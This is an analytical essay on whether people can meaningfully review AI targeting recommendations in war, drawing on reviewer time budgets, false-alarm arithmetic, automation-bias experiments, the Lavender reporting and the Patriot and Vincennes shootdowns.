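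If most first-day targets were on prepared lists, reviewers had more than 24 hours to check them, though they may not have used the time. Assuming eight-hour days, Sankar's 2003 figures come to 50 to 100 hours of work per target. One person working for two weeks would have had five to ten minutes per target, depending on the length of the days. Sankar works for the company that sells the software, and the two weeks may cover only compiling the list, with others doing the vetting and legal review. Still, anyone who takes the comparison as proof of efficiency must also accept that the person who compiled the list spent very little time on each entry.

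Prepared lists also get used up as a campaign goes on. Klare reports that the system could review damage assessments after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. At the 2003 rate of work, 400 new targets a day would have required at least 2,500 analysts. So either the prepared lists were very long, or staff spent far less time on each later target than staff did in 2003.

### A time budget for reviewers

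*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI output where errors are costly, puts the limit on review in a short formula:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If vetting a target properly takes 30 minutes and 1,000 arrive in a day, the reviews take 500 hours. Twenty people on duty around the clock supply 480 hours, which is slightly too few even if they lose no time to meals, discussion or waiting for files to load.

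The table below extends this calculation. It is only illustrative, because the number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran campaign is not public. The last column assumes that one lawyer is on duty at any time and has to look at every target.

| Targets arriving | Time per target, 20 reviewers always on duty | Time per target, one lawyer always on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 300 a day | 96 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
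| 500 a day | 57.6 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 28.8 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 a day | 5.8 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | 1.2 minutes | 3.6 seconds |

The times for the 20 reviewers are in person-minutes, so if two people have to examine each target, each has half the listed time. Keeping 20 people on duty day and night takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The lawyer's column matters because several people normally handle each target, and the scarcest specialist limits how many targets can be checked. Doubling the number of imagery analysts would not give the lawyer any more time.

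The 20 reviewers have time for real checking at 300 to 500 targets a day, if they do nothing else, but at 1,000 an hour they only have time to look at a picture and read a few lines. An estimate from inside the US Army is in the same range. *Killing More with Less Using AI*, a blog essay by Eltaher, relays a 2024 Bloomberg report in which a targeting officer of the 18th Airborne Corps put the pace at about 80 potential targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." At the pace with Maven, 13 people could get through 1,000 targets an hour, so the Army's ambition is more realistic than it sounds, provided that 45 seconds is enough.

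The number 20 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes the comparison, Whitworth repeated it in 2025 and added that the small cell had outperformed the old one, and a Palantir architect told an interviewer they had seen "stats" to that effect. These accounts all seem to rest on that one series of exercises.

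It is also unclear by what measure the cells matched each other. Probasco, writing about how the Army built the system, gives no error rates for either cell and says the commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Exercises also differ from war because the units fire at practice targets, but they did reveal some errors. Soldiers noticed that changes in the weather were making an algorithm perform worse, and had the developers improve it.

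*Flow-by-Flow* separates the errors that reviewers catch from the ones they miss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of these. They record 40 errors and miss ten. If they then have to hurry and catch only 40 percent, they record 20 errors and miss 30. The commander could mistake the drop in recorded errors for progress, even though three times as many wrong targets get through.

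The paper also cites research on patent examiners. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Patent examination is very different from targeting, but both require people to look for evidence against something that arrives with a well-made case in its favour.

### False alarms when targets are rare

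The time budget treats every recommendation alike. In a wide search, most of them may be wrong, even with a good detector.

Suppose software scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It detects 90 percent of the launchers and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of the other vehicles. It will flag 90 launchers and 999 ordinary vehicles. Only about one flag in 12 is correct, even though the software is right about 99 percent of ordinary vehicles.

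Twenty reviewers now have to check 1,089 flags. At half an hour per flag, they need a little over a day, and many of the vehicles will have moved by then. At 1.2 minutes per flag, they finish in just over an hour. If at that speed they correctly dismiss nine out of ten false alarms and keep nine out of ten launchers, they pass on 81 launchers and about 100 ordinary vehicles, so more than half of the targets they pass on are wrong.

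A second sensor can do much better. If it is as good as the first and makes independent mistakes, requiring both to agree leaves 81 launchers and about ten ordinary vehicles. Combining sensors this way removes most of the false alarms before anyone has to spend time on them, which is a strong argument for sensor fusion, but only if their mistakes are independent.

Raising the detection threshold would also reduce the number of recommendations to check, but a commander whose troops are under rocket fire will not readily accept more missed launchers. The large number of false alarms therefore partly reflects a judgment that missing a launcher is worse than raising a false alarm.

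### Experiments on how much one person can supervise

Researchers have tested the limits of supervision mostly with drones and missiles. In an experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles that flew themselves. While doing secondary tasks, the participants had to redirect missiles to urgent new targets, which appeared every four minutes in one condition and every two minutes in another.

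They managed with 8 and 12, but with 16 they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation, even when new targets arrived at the slower pace. Studies of air traffic controllers have found a similar decline at about 17 aircraft. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, caution that such results are rather narrow, but take them as evidence that people reach a limit even when they only plan and supervise.

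Performance also declined once participants were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. If this applies to reviewing targets, the table above overstates the usable time. Only about 20 of the 28.8 minutes would be usable, and about 50 seconds of the 1.2 minutes.

The limit exists because people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so other problems have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, worked this into a formula for the largest number of drones one operator can handle:

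capacity = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can operate without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each drone can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can handle six drones. If each drone also waits three minutes before the operator gets to it, the operator can handle only three.

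In simulations with four drones attacking air defences, including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the operator's predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators did not notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones acted on their own unless the operator objected, including waiting time cut predicted capacity by 36 percent. Reviewers with a queue of targets have the same difficulty. A launcher that is about to move may be ninth on the list, and reviewers have to notice this before they can act.

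Estimates of operator capacity vary a good deal. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compare several studies whose results range from about five combat drones per operator to 12 highly autonomous missiles. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a later study of automated vehicles, describes the question as still unresolved and attributes this to earlier experiments that mixed up monitoring with intervening. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones, but the researchers needed a separate study to find out how many the operator could use for a mission. The distinction also matters for targeting, because watching tracks on a map is closer to monitoring, while deciding whether one of them is a launcher is closer to the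 mission work.

None of these participants had to work out whether a proposed target was genuine, so the experiments cannot show the maximum number of recommendations a person can check in an hour. They do suggest that the goal of 1,000 an hour would be hard to meet. Split among 20 people, that rate gives each person a new decision every 72 seconds, whereas the faster condition in the missile experiment presented a new target every two minutes.

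During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air defence system had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire in automatic mode. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan judge 15 seconds too short to recognise a false radar target or to ask anyone else whether an aircraft was friendly. In automatic mode the Patriot did more than recommend targets, since it fired unless someone stopped it. But a reviewer who has 15 seconds for each recommendation also has no time to consult anyone else.

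### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people directly with software in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second and third trials, held at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, military operators worked with software that companies had developed in a few weeks.

In the second trial, that summer, the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* adds that the software was about as accurate as the people. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid,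 and changing one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

Six thousand solutions is about 300 per problem. The software produced them in an hour, but glancing at each for one second would take a person an hour and 40 minutes. In practice the user would see only the few that the software ranked highest. A correctable error in one algorithm can also spoil a large share of the recommendations at once, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time may not notice that they all went wrong for the same reason.

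The third trial, in September, dealt with courses of action, which are plans for carrying out a mission. It involved seven teams, six from companies and one from the Air Force's innovation unit, with American, Canadian and British operators. In the Air Force account *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that the software produced plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven percent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

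This large difference is a good reason not to do all the planning by hand. However, the comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. The account also omits the number of plans and who judged them. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays manually. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point. That description is less impressive than the 97 percent figure, but perhaps closer to how an officer would use the output.

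The trial's main limitation for this question is what it measured. A viable plan, with enough fuel and a safe route, can still send a bomber to the wrong target, such as a truck full of pipe. Henley gives the time it took to make a plan but not the time it took a person to check one. If an officer needs five minutes to find the flaw in a plan that the software made in one, the officer becomes the slowest part of the process, and the pressure to skip the check grows as the software improves.

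### Lavender and the Gospel

The shortest review times in public reporting come from Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

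A related system, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. With the new system, he said, it had produced 100 in a day and attacked about half of them.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the 20-second reviews as an example of a person who is present without overseeing anything. That is fair if the report is accurate. Reviewers looked for women because the armed groups have none in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check would catch hardly any other mistakes. It could not catch a man who was listed because he shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

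The 10 percent figure is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so it is not comparable to the 1 percent in the launcher example, which is the share of ordinary vehicles that set off an alarm. That 1 percent false-alarm rate meant that 92 percent of the flags were wrong. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were wrongly marked. That number also depends on whom the army counted as a militant, and the investigation does not establish that the army attacked everyone on the list.

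The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Later accounts that follow the army's description treat Lavender as one source among several and dispute that it issued a list of people to kill.

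This disagreement is partly about words, since a database that combines several sources and ranks people by the result does much of what Abraham described, whatever the army calls it. The dispute over the reviews is more substantial, but both sides could be right, since the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. Records of how long each file was open before approval could settle the matter, but none are public. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review that covers both systems, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the exact role of such software in a particular use of force. The 20-second figure is best read as testimony about how some officers worked at some point in the war, not as an average for the whole army.

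If the testimony is right, the volume of targets doesn't explain the 20-second reviews very well. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. Twenty reviewers on duty at all times for 30 days could have spent 23 minutes on each person. The real staff may have been smaller and had other work, and many targets were probably urgent. Even so, a headquarters that approves a name in 20 seconds has usually decided how many reviewers to assign and how fast they must work. One officer told Abraham that he had added nothing as a human beyond a stamp of approval, which suggests that the short reviews also reflected what his superiors expected a review to achieve.

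### Does less data gathering leave more time to think?

Supporters of these systems reasonably reply that if software gathers the data, people can work faster and still think longer about each target. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian officer in the third DASH trial, likewise said that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

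Taken literally, Cukor's figures imply that analysts would have about 33 times as much time for analysis if the software removed all of the gathering and they spent the whole day analyzing data. The time they could spend on each target would depend on how many more targets each of them had to handle.

| Targets per analyst, compared with before | Analysis time per target, compared with before |
|---|---|
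| The same | 33 times as much |
| 10 times as many | 3.3 times as much |
| 33 times as many | The same |
| 50 times as many | Two thirds |
| 100 times as many | One third |

The reply works well for a moderate increase in targets. If the same staff handled ten times as many, which is the increase CSIS gives for the first day in Iran, analysts could still spend three times as long thinking about each one. But they would have less time per target than before if the number rose from 100 a day to 5,000. In the Scarlet Dragon comparison, a hundredth of the staff did the same work, which leaves a third of the analysis time per target.

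Cukor was speaking from memory about analysts in general, and nobody measured the 97 percent in the Iraq cell. Software may also do part of the analysis, so that a person needs less time to reach the same standard. The two favourite claims about Maven are that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 and that it gives analysts more time to think. The table still shows why these are hard to combine. A commander can use the saved time to examine each target more closely, strike more targets or cut staff. The published figures on Maven's success are almost all about speed, volume and headcount.

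Gathering information by hand sometimes also helped analysts check it. An analyst who had to call the drone unit for its video and then a colleague for a second report would probably have learned that the colleague had written the report from the same video. When both appear on the map automatically, the analyst saves two calls but has to find out some other way whether they share a source.

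## Do people notice when a recommendation is wrong?

An officer with ten minutes to review a target may still approve a strike on a truck full of pipe because the software labeled it a launcher. Researchers have studied this kind of mistake for decades, usually by giving people a computer aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. They call acting on wrong advice, as this officer does, an error of commission. An error of omission is overlooking something because the computer raised no alert, such as a real launcher that the software didn't mark with a yellow box.

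An aid can improve results even if people seldom catch its mistakes. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA report, people with an aid responded correctly to about 89 percent of events, compared with about 84 percent for people without one. The aid was right 88 percent of the time, so its users did about as well as if they had always followed it. If an unaided person and the aid made independent mistakes, at least one of them would be right 98 percent of the time, and someone who always knew which to believe could have come close to that.

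### Showing the data or recommending a target

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman ran one of the experiments that most resemble the work of a targeting cell. Their 18 participants used a map of a simulated battlefield to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it, while also dealing with a communications window. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe the set-up and results in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*.

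Participants worked with four kinds of aid. An information aid listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. The other three were decision aids. One ranked all the pairings, another gave only the top three, and the last gave only the top one. The researchers set the aids to be right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

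When the aids were right, people made more accurate decisions, and the decision aids helped more than the information aid. The decision aid that gave the single best choice helped most. Correct decision aids also made people significantly faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. This difference was especially large at 80 percent reliability and smaller at 60 percent.

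The full ranked list left out none of the options, yet wrong rankings misled people much as a wrong single answer did. A Maven user who can scroll down to every candidate target may therefore still be misled by a bad ranking. In an earlier experiment on a simulated air-defence task, Crocoll and Coury (1990) also found that imperfect automation did more harm when it recommended an identification than when it only gave information about the target's status.

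Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information, but should leave people more of the decision unless the software is perfectly reliable. They explain that an information aid keeps the raw data in view and makes users weigh the options themselves. This advice is harder to apply to sensor fusion. The participants saw distances between units, which are much closer to raw data than a fused label such as "launcher". The label counts as information because it doesn't tell anyone to fire, but it is already a conclusion, and users may not be able to see the data behind it.

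The designers of a control screen for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight faced a similar choice. Cummings and Guerlain argue in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that, with up to 128 missiles in one strike, software should obviously rule out those without enough fuel or the right warhead. It is less clear that software should pick the best of the remaining missiles, because the operator may know things it does not, such as that one missile may be losing its communications link or that an intelligence agency has warned that another target will soon appear.

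Cummings and Guerlain tested this second step on 64 engineering students, who trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz that six others failed. Each student then worked through two trials using a printed sheet that compared the missiles. One version of the sheet showed only the data, and the other added icons marking the computer's suggestions. Such suggestions are only the second level on a ten-level scale that runs from no assistance to a computer that ignores the human. Even so, the researchers found that more automation did not necessarily improve performance, and that the suggestions created a potential for automation bias. The Tomahawk design therefore kept automation of the final choice to a minimum. An experiment with students and paper sheets can justify a warning about automation bias, but it can't establish how often trained operators would follow a bad suggestion.

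### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People usually perform best overall with the most reliable aid, but they are worse at catching its errors than those of less reliable aids. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation: as an imperfect aid becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer and its users come to depend on it more.

Someone who checks software that is right 60 percent of the time finds an error in two out of five checks. With software that is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who handles 50 recommendations a day will see no errors on about three days out of five. Each check takes just as long but almost never finds an error, so skipping it begins to look sensible. The reviewer may not learn about the few errors that do occur if nobody reports back after a strike on the wrong truck.

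More reliable software can still be much safer overall. The figures below are invented, including the shares of errors that reviewers catch.

| | 80% reliable | 99% reliable | 99% reliable, with ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 60 | 8 | 80 |

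At the same volume, the better software cuts wrong approvals from 60 to 8, although reviewers miss a much larger share of the errors. The gain disappears if the headquarters responds by processing ten times as many targets.

Whether people notice a wrong recommendation may depend on how steady a system's reliability is, as well as how high. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied.

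Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, because people learn to ignore the alarm. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), a paper about submarine crews, cites figures from other fields. Cybersecurity teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day, of which 83 percent were false, and they could not act on two thirds of the alerts. In hospitals, between 85 and 99.4 percent of alarms are invalid. Conklin and colleagues expect submarine crews to either ignore an overloaded display or approve its output without checking it, but they have not tested this on a crew.

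Both habits could develop in the same targeting cell. In the earlier example of a wide search for launchers, 11 of 12 flags were false, so an analyst who watched the raw flags would have good reason to become dismissive. If a second sensor and a first round of review removed most of the false ones, an officer later in the process would see flags that were nearly all correct and would have good reason to become trusting. A single measure of the cell's "trust in AI" would miss this difference.

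### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Most experiments on automation bias have used small groups from one country. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China covered only city dwellers.

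Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to the features that distinguish the two. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They also randomised whether the recommendation was right.

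People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a little more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who were better at the task also switched less often on AI advice, from more than 25 percent of the time for those who got none of the five practice rounds right to about 18 percent for those who got all five right.

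However, a good aid should lead people to switch to correct answers, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Participants also had limited reason to stick to their own answers. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, when guessing would have given 2.5. It is reasonable for someone that close to guessing to defer when told that an extensively tested system disagrees. But four of the nine conditions gave correct advice and four gave wrong advice, so if the conditions were equally common, the "extensively tested" sources were right only half the time. The survey therefore provides better evidence about who defers to a machine than about who defers too much.

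One result bears more directly on judgment. Among participants with the least confidence in their own ability, those with more background in AI made better use of the AI's corrections. Accuracy in this low-confidence group rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

### West Point cadets and the public

Soldiers may behave differently from the public. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

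The main analysis covered only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could still confirm the right answer from the picture. The public changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds (143 of 1,592), and cadets did so in 3.9 percent (20 of 516). When Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for cadets. The 95 percent confidence interval for cadets was wide, from 4.4 to 12.1 percent, because they made so few of these errors.

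Cadets also paid more attention to how the source was described. They switched nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, and it made little difference whether it was described as an AI or a human. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between any of these descriptions. This is good evidence that the cadets were better calibrated, though the descriptions in this experiment were uninformative.

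The paper also reports that both groups refused correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and cites this as a sign that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias. The published counts give some reason to doubt this. The paper states that it kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of those rounds, there would be 1,560 rounds before any were excluded, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. If rounds with agreement were included, participants who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having refused correct advice, and the 45 percent would greatly overstate aversion.

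The finding about wrong advice holds despite this problem and may even be understated. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they probably began with more right answers that wrong advice could change.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. They take courses on AI and on decision-making in war, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way. But the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it in 2025. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. That is true, but the experiment measures how people respond to an AI's advice, and three years of seeing chatbots give confident but false answers could well have changed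 that. The cadets had also volunteered for the study, in return for a very small amount of course credit, and the Army had selected them before it trained them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin accept that they cannot prove the training caused the difference.

### How far the experiments carry over

The online survey was probably easier than real targeting in some respects. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish it, were not tired from a night shift, had no superior waiting for an answer and saw no live video that kept changing while they decided. In other respects it was harder, since a real analyst often has more than ten seconds and can ask a colleague. The cadets also had nothing to lose by being careless, whereas a real analyst knows that a mistake may kill someone.

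Whether people form their own judgment before seeing the recommendation may matter more than any of this. Survey participants always gave their own answer first, so they had a judgment to defend. On a Maven screen, the box and the label usually come first. An analyst who sees "launcher" before looking closely at the truck may never form an independent opinion, so the survey could easily underestimate how often that analyst would accept a wrong label.

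The survey was also unlikely to produce the overtrust that comes from experience. Participants received feedback only in the practice rounds, before they had any advice, so they could not learn over weeks that the aid was nearly always right. Rovira's experiment, which tested different levels of reliability, is better evidence on this point, although it involved only 18 people.

In the easier rounds of both the survey and the cadet study, the evidence needed to catch an error was in the picture itself. In the truck example, that evidence was in footage from an hour earlier that nobody had opened. A person can be good at comparing a picture with a guide and still not think to look for other footage. None of these experiments tested that kind of search, which is closer to what verification requires.

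The evidence also leaves out errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only when they received a recommendation. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) cites an experiment by Paula Durlach with a military map display. People noticed 79 percent of the changes in an icon's position, such as an enemy unit moving, but only 37 percent when something else happened on the screen at the same moment, such as a window closing. A busy targeting display has many such distractions.

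Automation can help people notice changes. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser asked participants to supervise a drone and a ground robot while watching a map for changes. Participants noticed more changes when software recognised the drone's targets for them, because they had less to do. They did better still when the software stepped in only after they had started missing changes. Target recognition software may therefore help people notice when something else has moved, even though it makes them less likely to question a target.

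The experiments broadly agree that some people follow wrong advice even when they could see that it is wrong, and that people who are good at the task do this less. But applying a percentage from these experiments, such as the cadets' 8.3 percent, to a targeting cell in wartime would be a guess.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Accidents show how crews respond under real pressure, which surveys lack, but they don't show how often crews respond correctly. The two Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq are the standard military examples of automation bias.

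On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The track met all the criteria for a missile, and the crew fired.

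The display was wrong, but little else on the crew's screen contradicted it. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the classification because missiles do not answer IFF queries, but neither do friendly aircraft with faulty transponders. The board thought the Tornado's equipment had most likely failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which limited its view of the wider air picture.

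According to the board, the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many types that exist worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. A crew that knew this would have had a reason to doubt the symbol. The board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change its flight path. The crew had about a minute to decide. Waiting for part of that minute might have been their only real check, but a crew that believes a missile is coming has a strong reason not to wait.

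On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot personnel had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

Accounts differ on how long Patriot crews had to veto the computer. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* gives ten seconds, while the figure quoted earlier was 15. In the British account of the Tornado, however, the crew decided to launch, which makes the launch an error of commission and closer to an officer's approval of a recommended target.

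*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) places more of the responsibility for automation bias on the organisation, although the term can make it sound like a weakness of individual operators. The paper contrasts the Army, which favoured the system's judgment in managing Patriot, with the Navy, which favoured the crew's judgment in managing Aegis, its combat system for ships. A soldier who has trained to trust the display and does so under attack is following the training. The cadet experiment differs because no one had ordered the participants to trust the aid.

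### The Vincennes shootdown of 1988

The Navy's approach did not prevent a deadlier mistake on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, and its crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with the data that Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed that the aircraft climbed the whole time and sent a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but several crew members reported that it was descending. The investigators found that the system had worked as designed, and suggested that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

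One operator also reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The recordings showed no such reply from the airliner. The investigators thought the operator's equipment was probably still querying the area around Bandar Abbas airport, where the flight had taken off, and had picked up a military aircraft there. If so, the operator assigned a real signal to the wrong aircraft, much as fusion software does when it swaps two tracks.

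The crew misread data that pointed to an airliner, which isn't quite the same as overruling a recommendation. Researchers still often use the case as an example of people rejecting a machine that was right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Their claim goes further than the investigation's findings. Aegis supplied the altitude and the transponder code, but its radar could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had to decide what it was. The civilian code was not conclusive, since military aircraft can also send one.

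The most important fact, that the aircraft was climbing, was also hard to see. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that the display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. To find out whether it was climbing, operators had to compare readings from different times and do the subtraction in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, in the middle of a battle.

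| | Patriot and the Tornado | Vincennes and Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | Rising altitude readings and a civilian transponder code |
| What the crew believed | A missile was attacking them | A fighter was descending towards them |
| What was there | A British aircraft returning to base | A climbing airliner |
| A check that might have exposed the error | Waiting to see whether the flight path changed | Comparing two altitude readings |

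The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know how broadly its software defined a missile, and the Vincennes crew needed a number on the screen that showed whether Flight 655 was climbing or descending. General advice about trust would not have helped both crews. Telling them to trust the display more might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crew already trusted its display, and telling them to trust it less would have helped only with the Tornado.

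## Do explanations, confidence scores and summaries help people check?

Extra information on the screen, such as the rate of climb that the Vincennes display lacked, might help reviewers catch wrong targeting recommendations. In experiments, some displays helped people reject wrong advice, but others made them more likely to accept it.

In the truck example, the officer might see any of the following next to the label "launcher".

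| Display | What the officer learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence score of 0.9 | How strongly the software favours "launcher" | Why, and whether this truck is an exception |
| A highlighted image region | The label depends mostly on the tube | What the tube is |
| Similar past cases | Earlier trucks with similar loads were launchers | Look-alikes that nobody labelled or stored |
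| The underlying sources | What the video and the second report contain, with their times and origins | Anything nobody attached to the file |
| A language-model summary | The main points of the file | Details the model dropped, such as the second report's origin |

Software can find the region to highlight by hiding parts of the image in turn and recording how much the score drops. It finds past cases by searching an archive for images that the model processes in a similar way. These might include a truckload of pipe, which would at least raise the possibility that the current image shows the same thing. The officer would have to open both sources and notice that they describe the same video to discover that the second report is a copy. The table leads to the footage from an hour earlier only if a person or search tool has added it to the file.

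### Confidence scores

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students each chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for 200 simulated missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (right 90 percent of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60 percent of the time). These students paid attention to the labels. They rejected more wrong advice when the software was only somewhat confident, but they also rejected more correct advice, and they were no more accurate overall than the students without labels.

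Arithmetic explains much of this. If the software is 60 percent sure of one vehicle, the other is the better choice only 40 percent of the time, so a student with nothing else to go on should follow the advice at either level of confidence. Seeing the confidence level did help pilots in an earlier study of ice on aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 percent of the time, so the pilots were usually right to reject it. Targeting differs from both studies because striking the wrong target and failing to strike the right one are not equally bad. An officer may reasonably refuse to strike at 60 percent, even though the label is more likely right than wrong.

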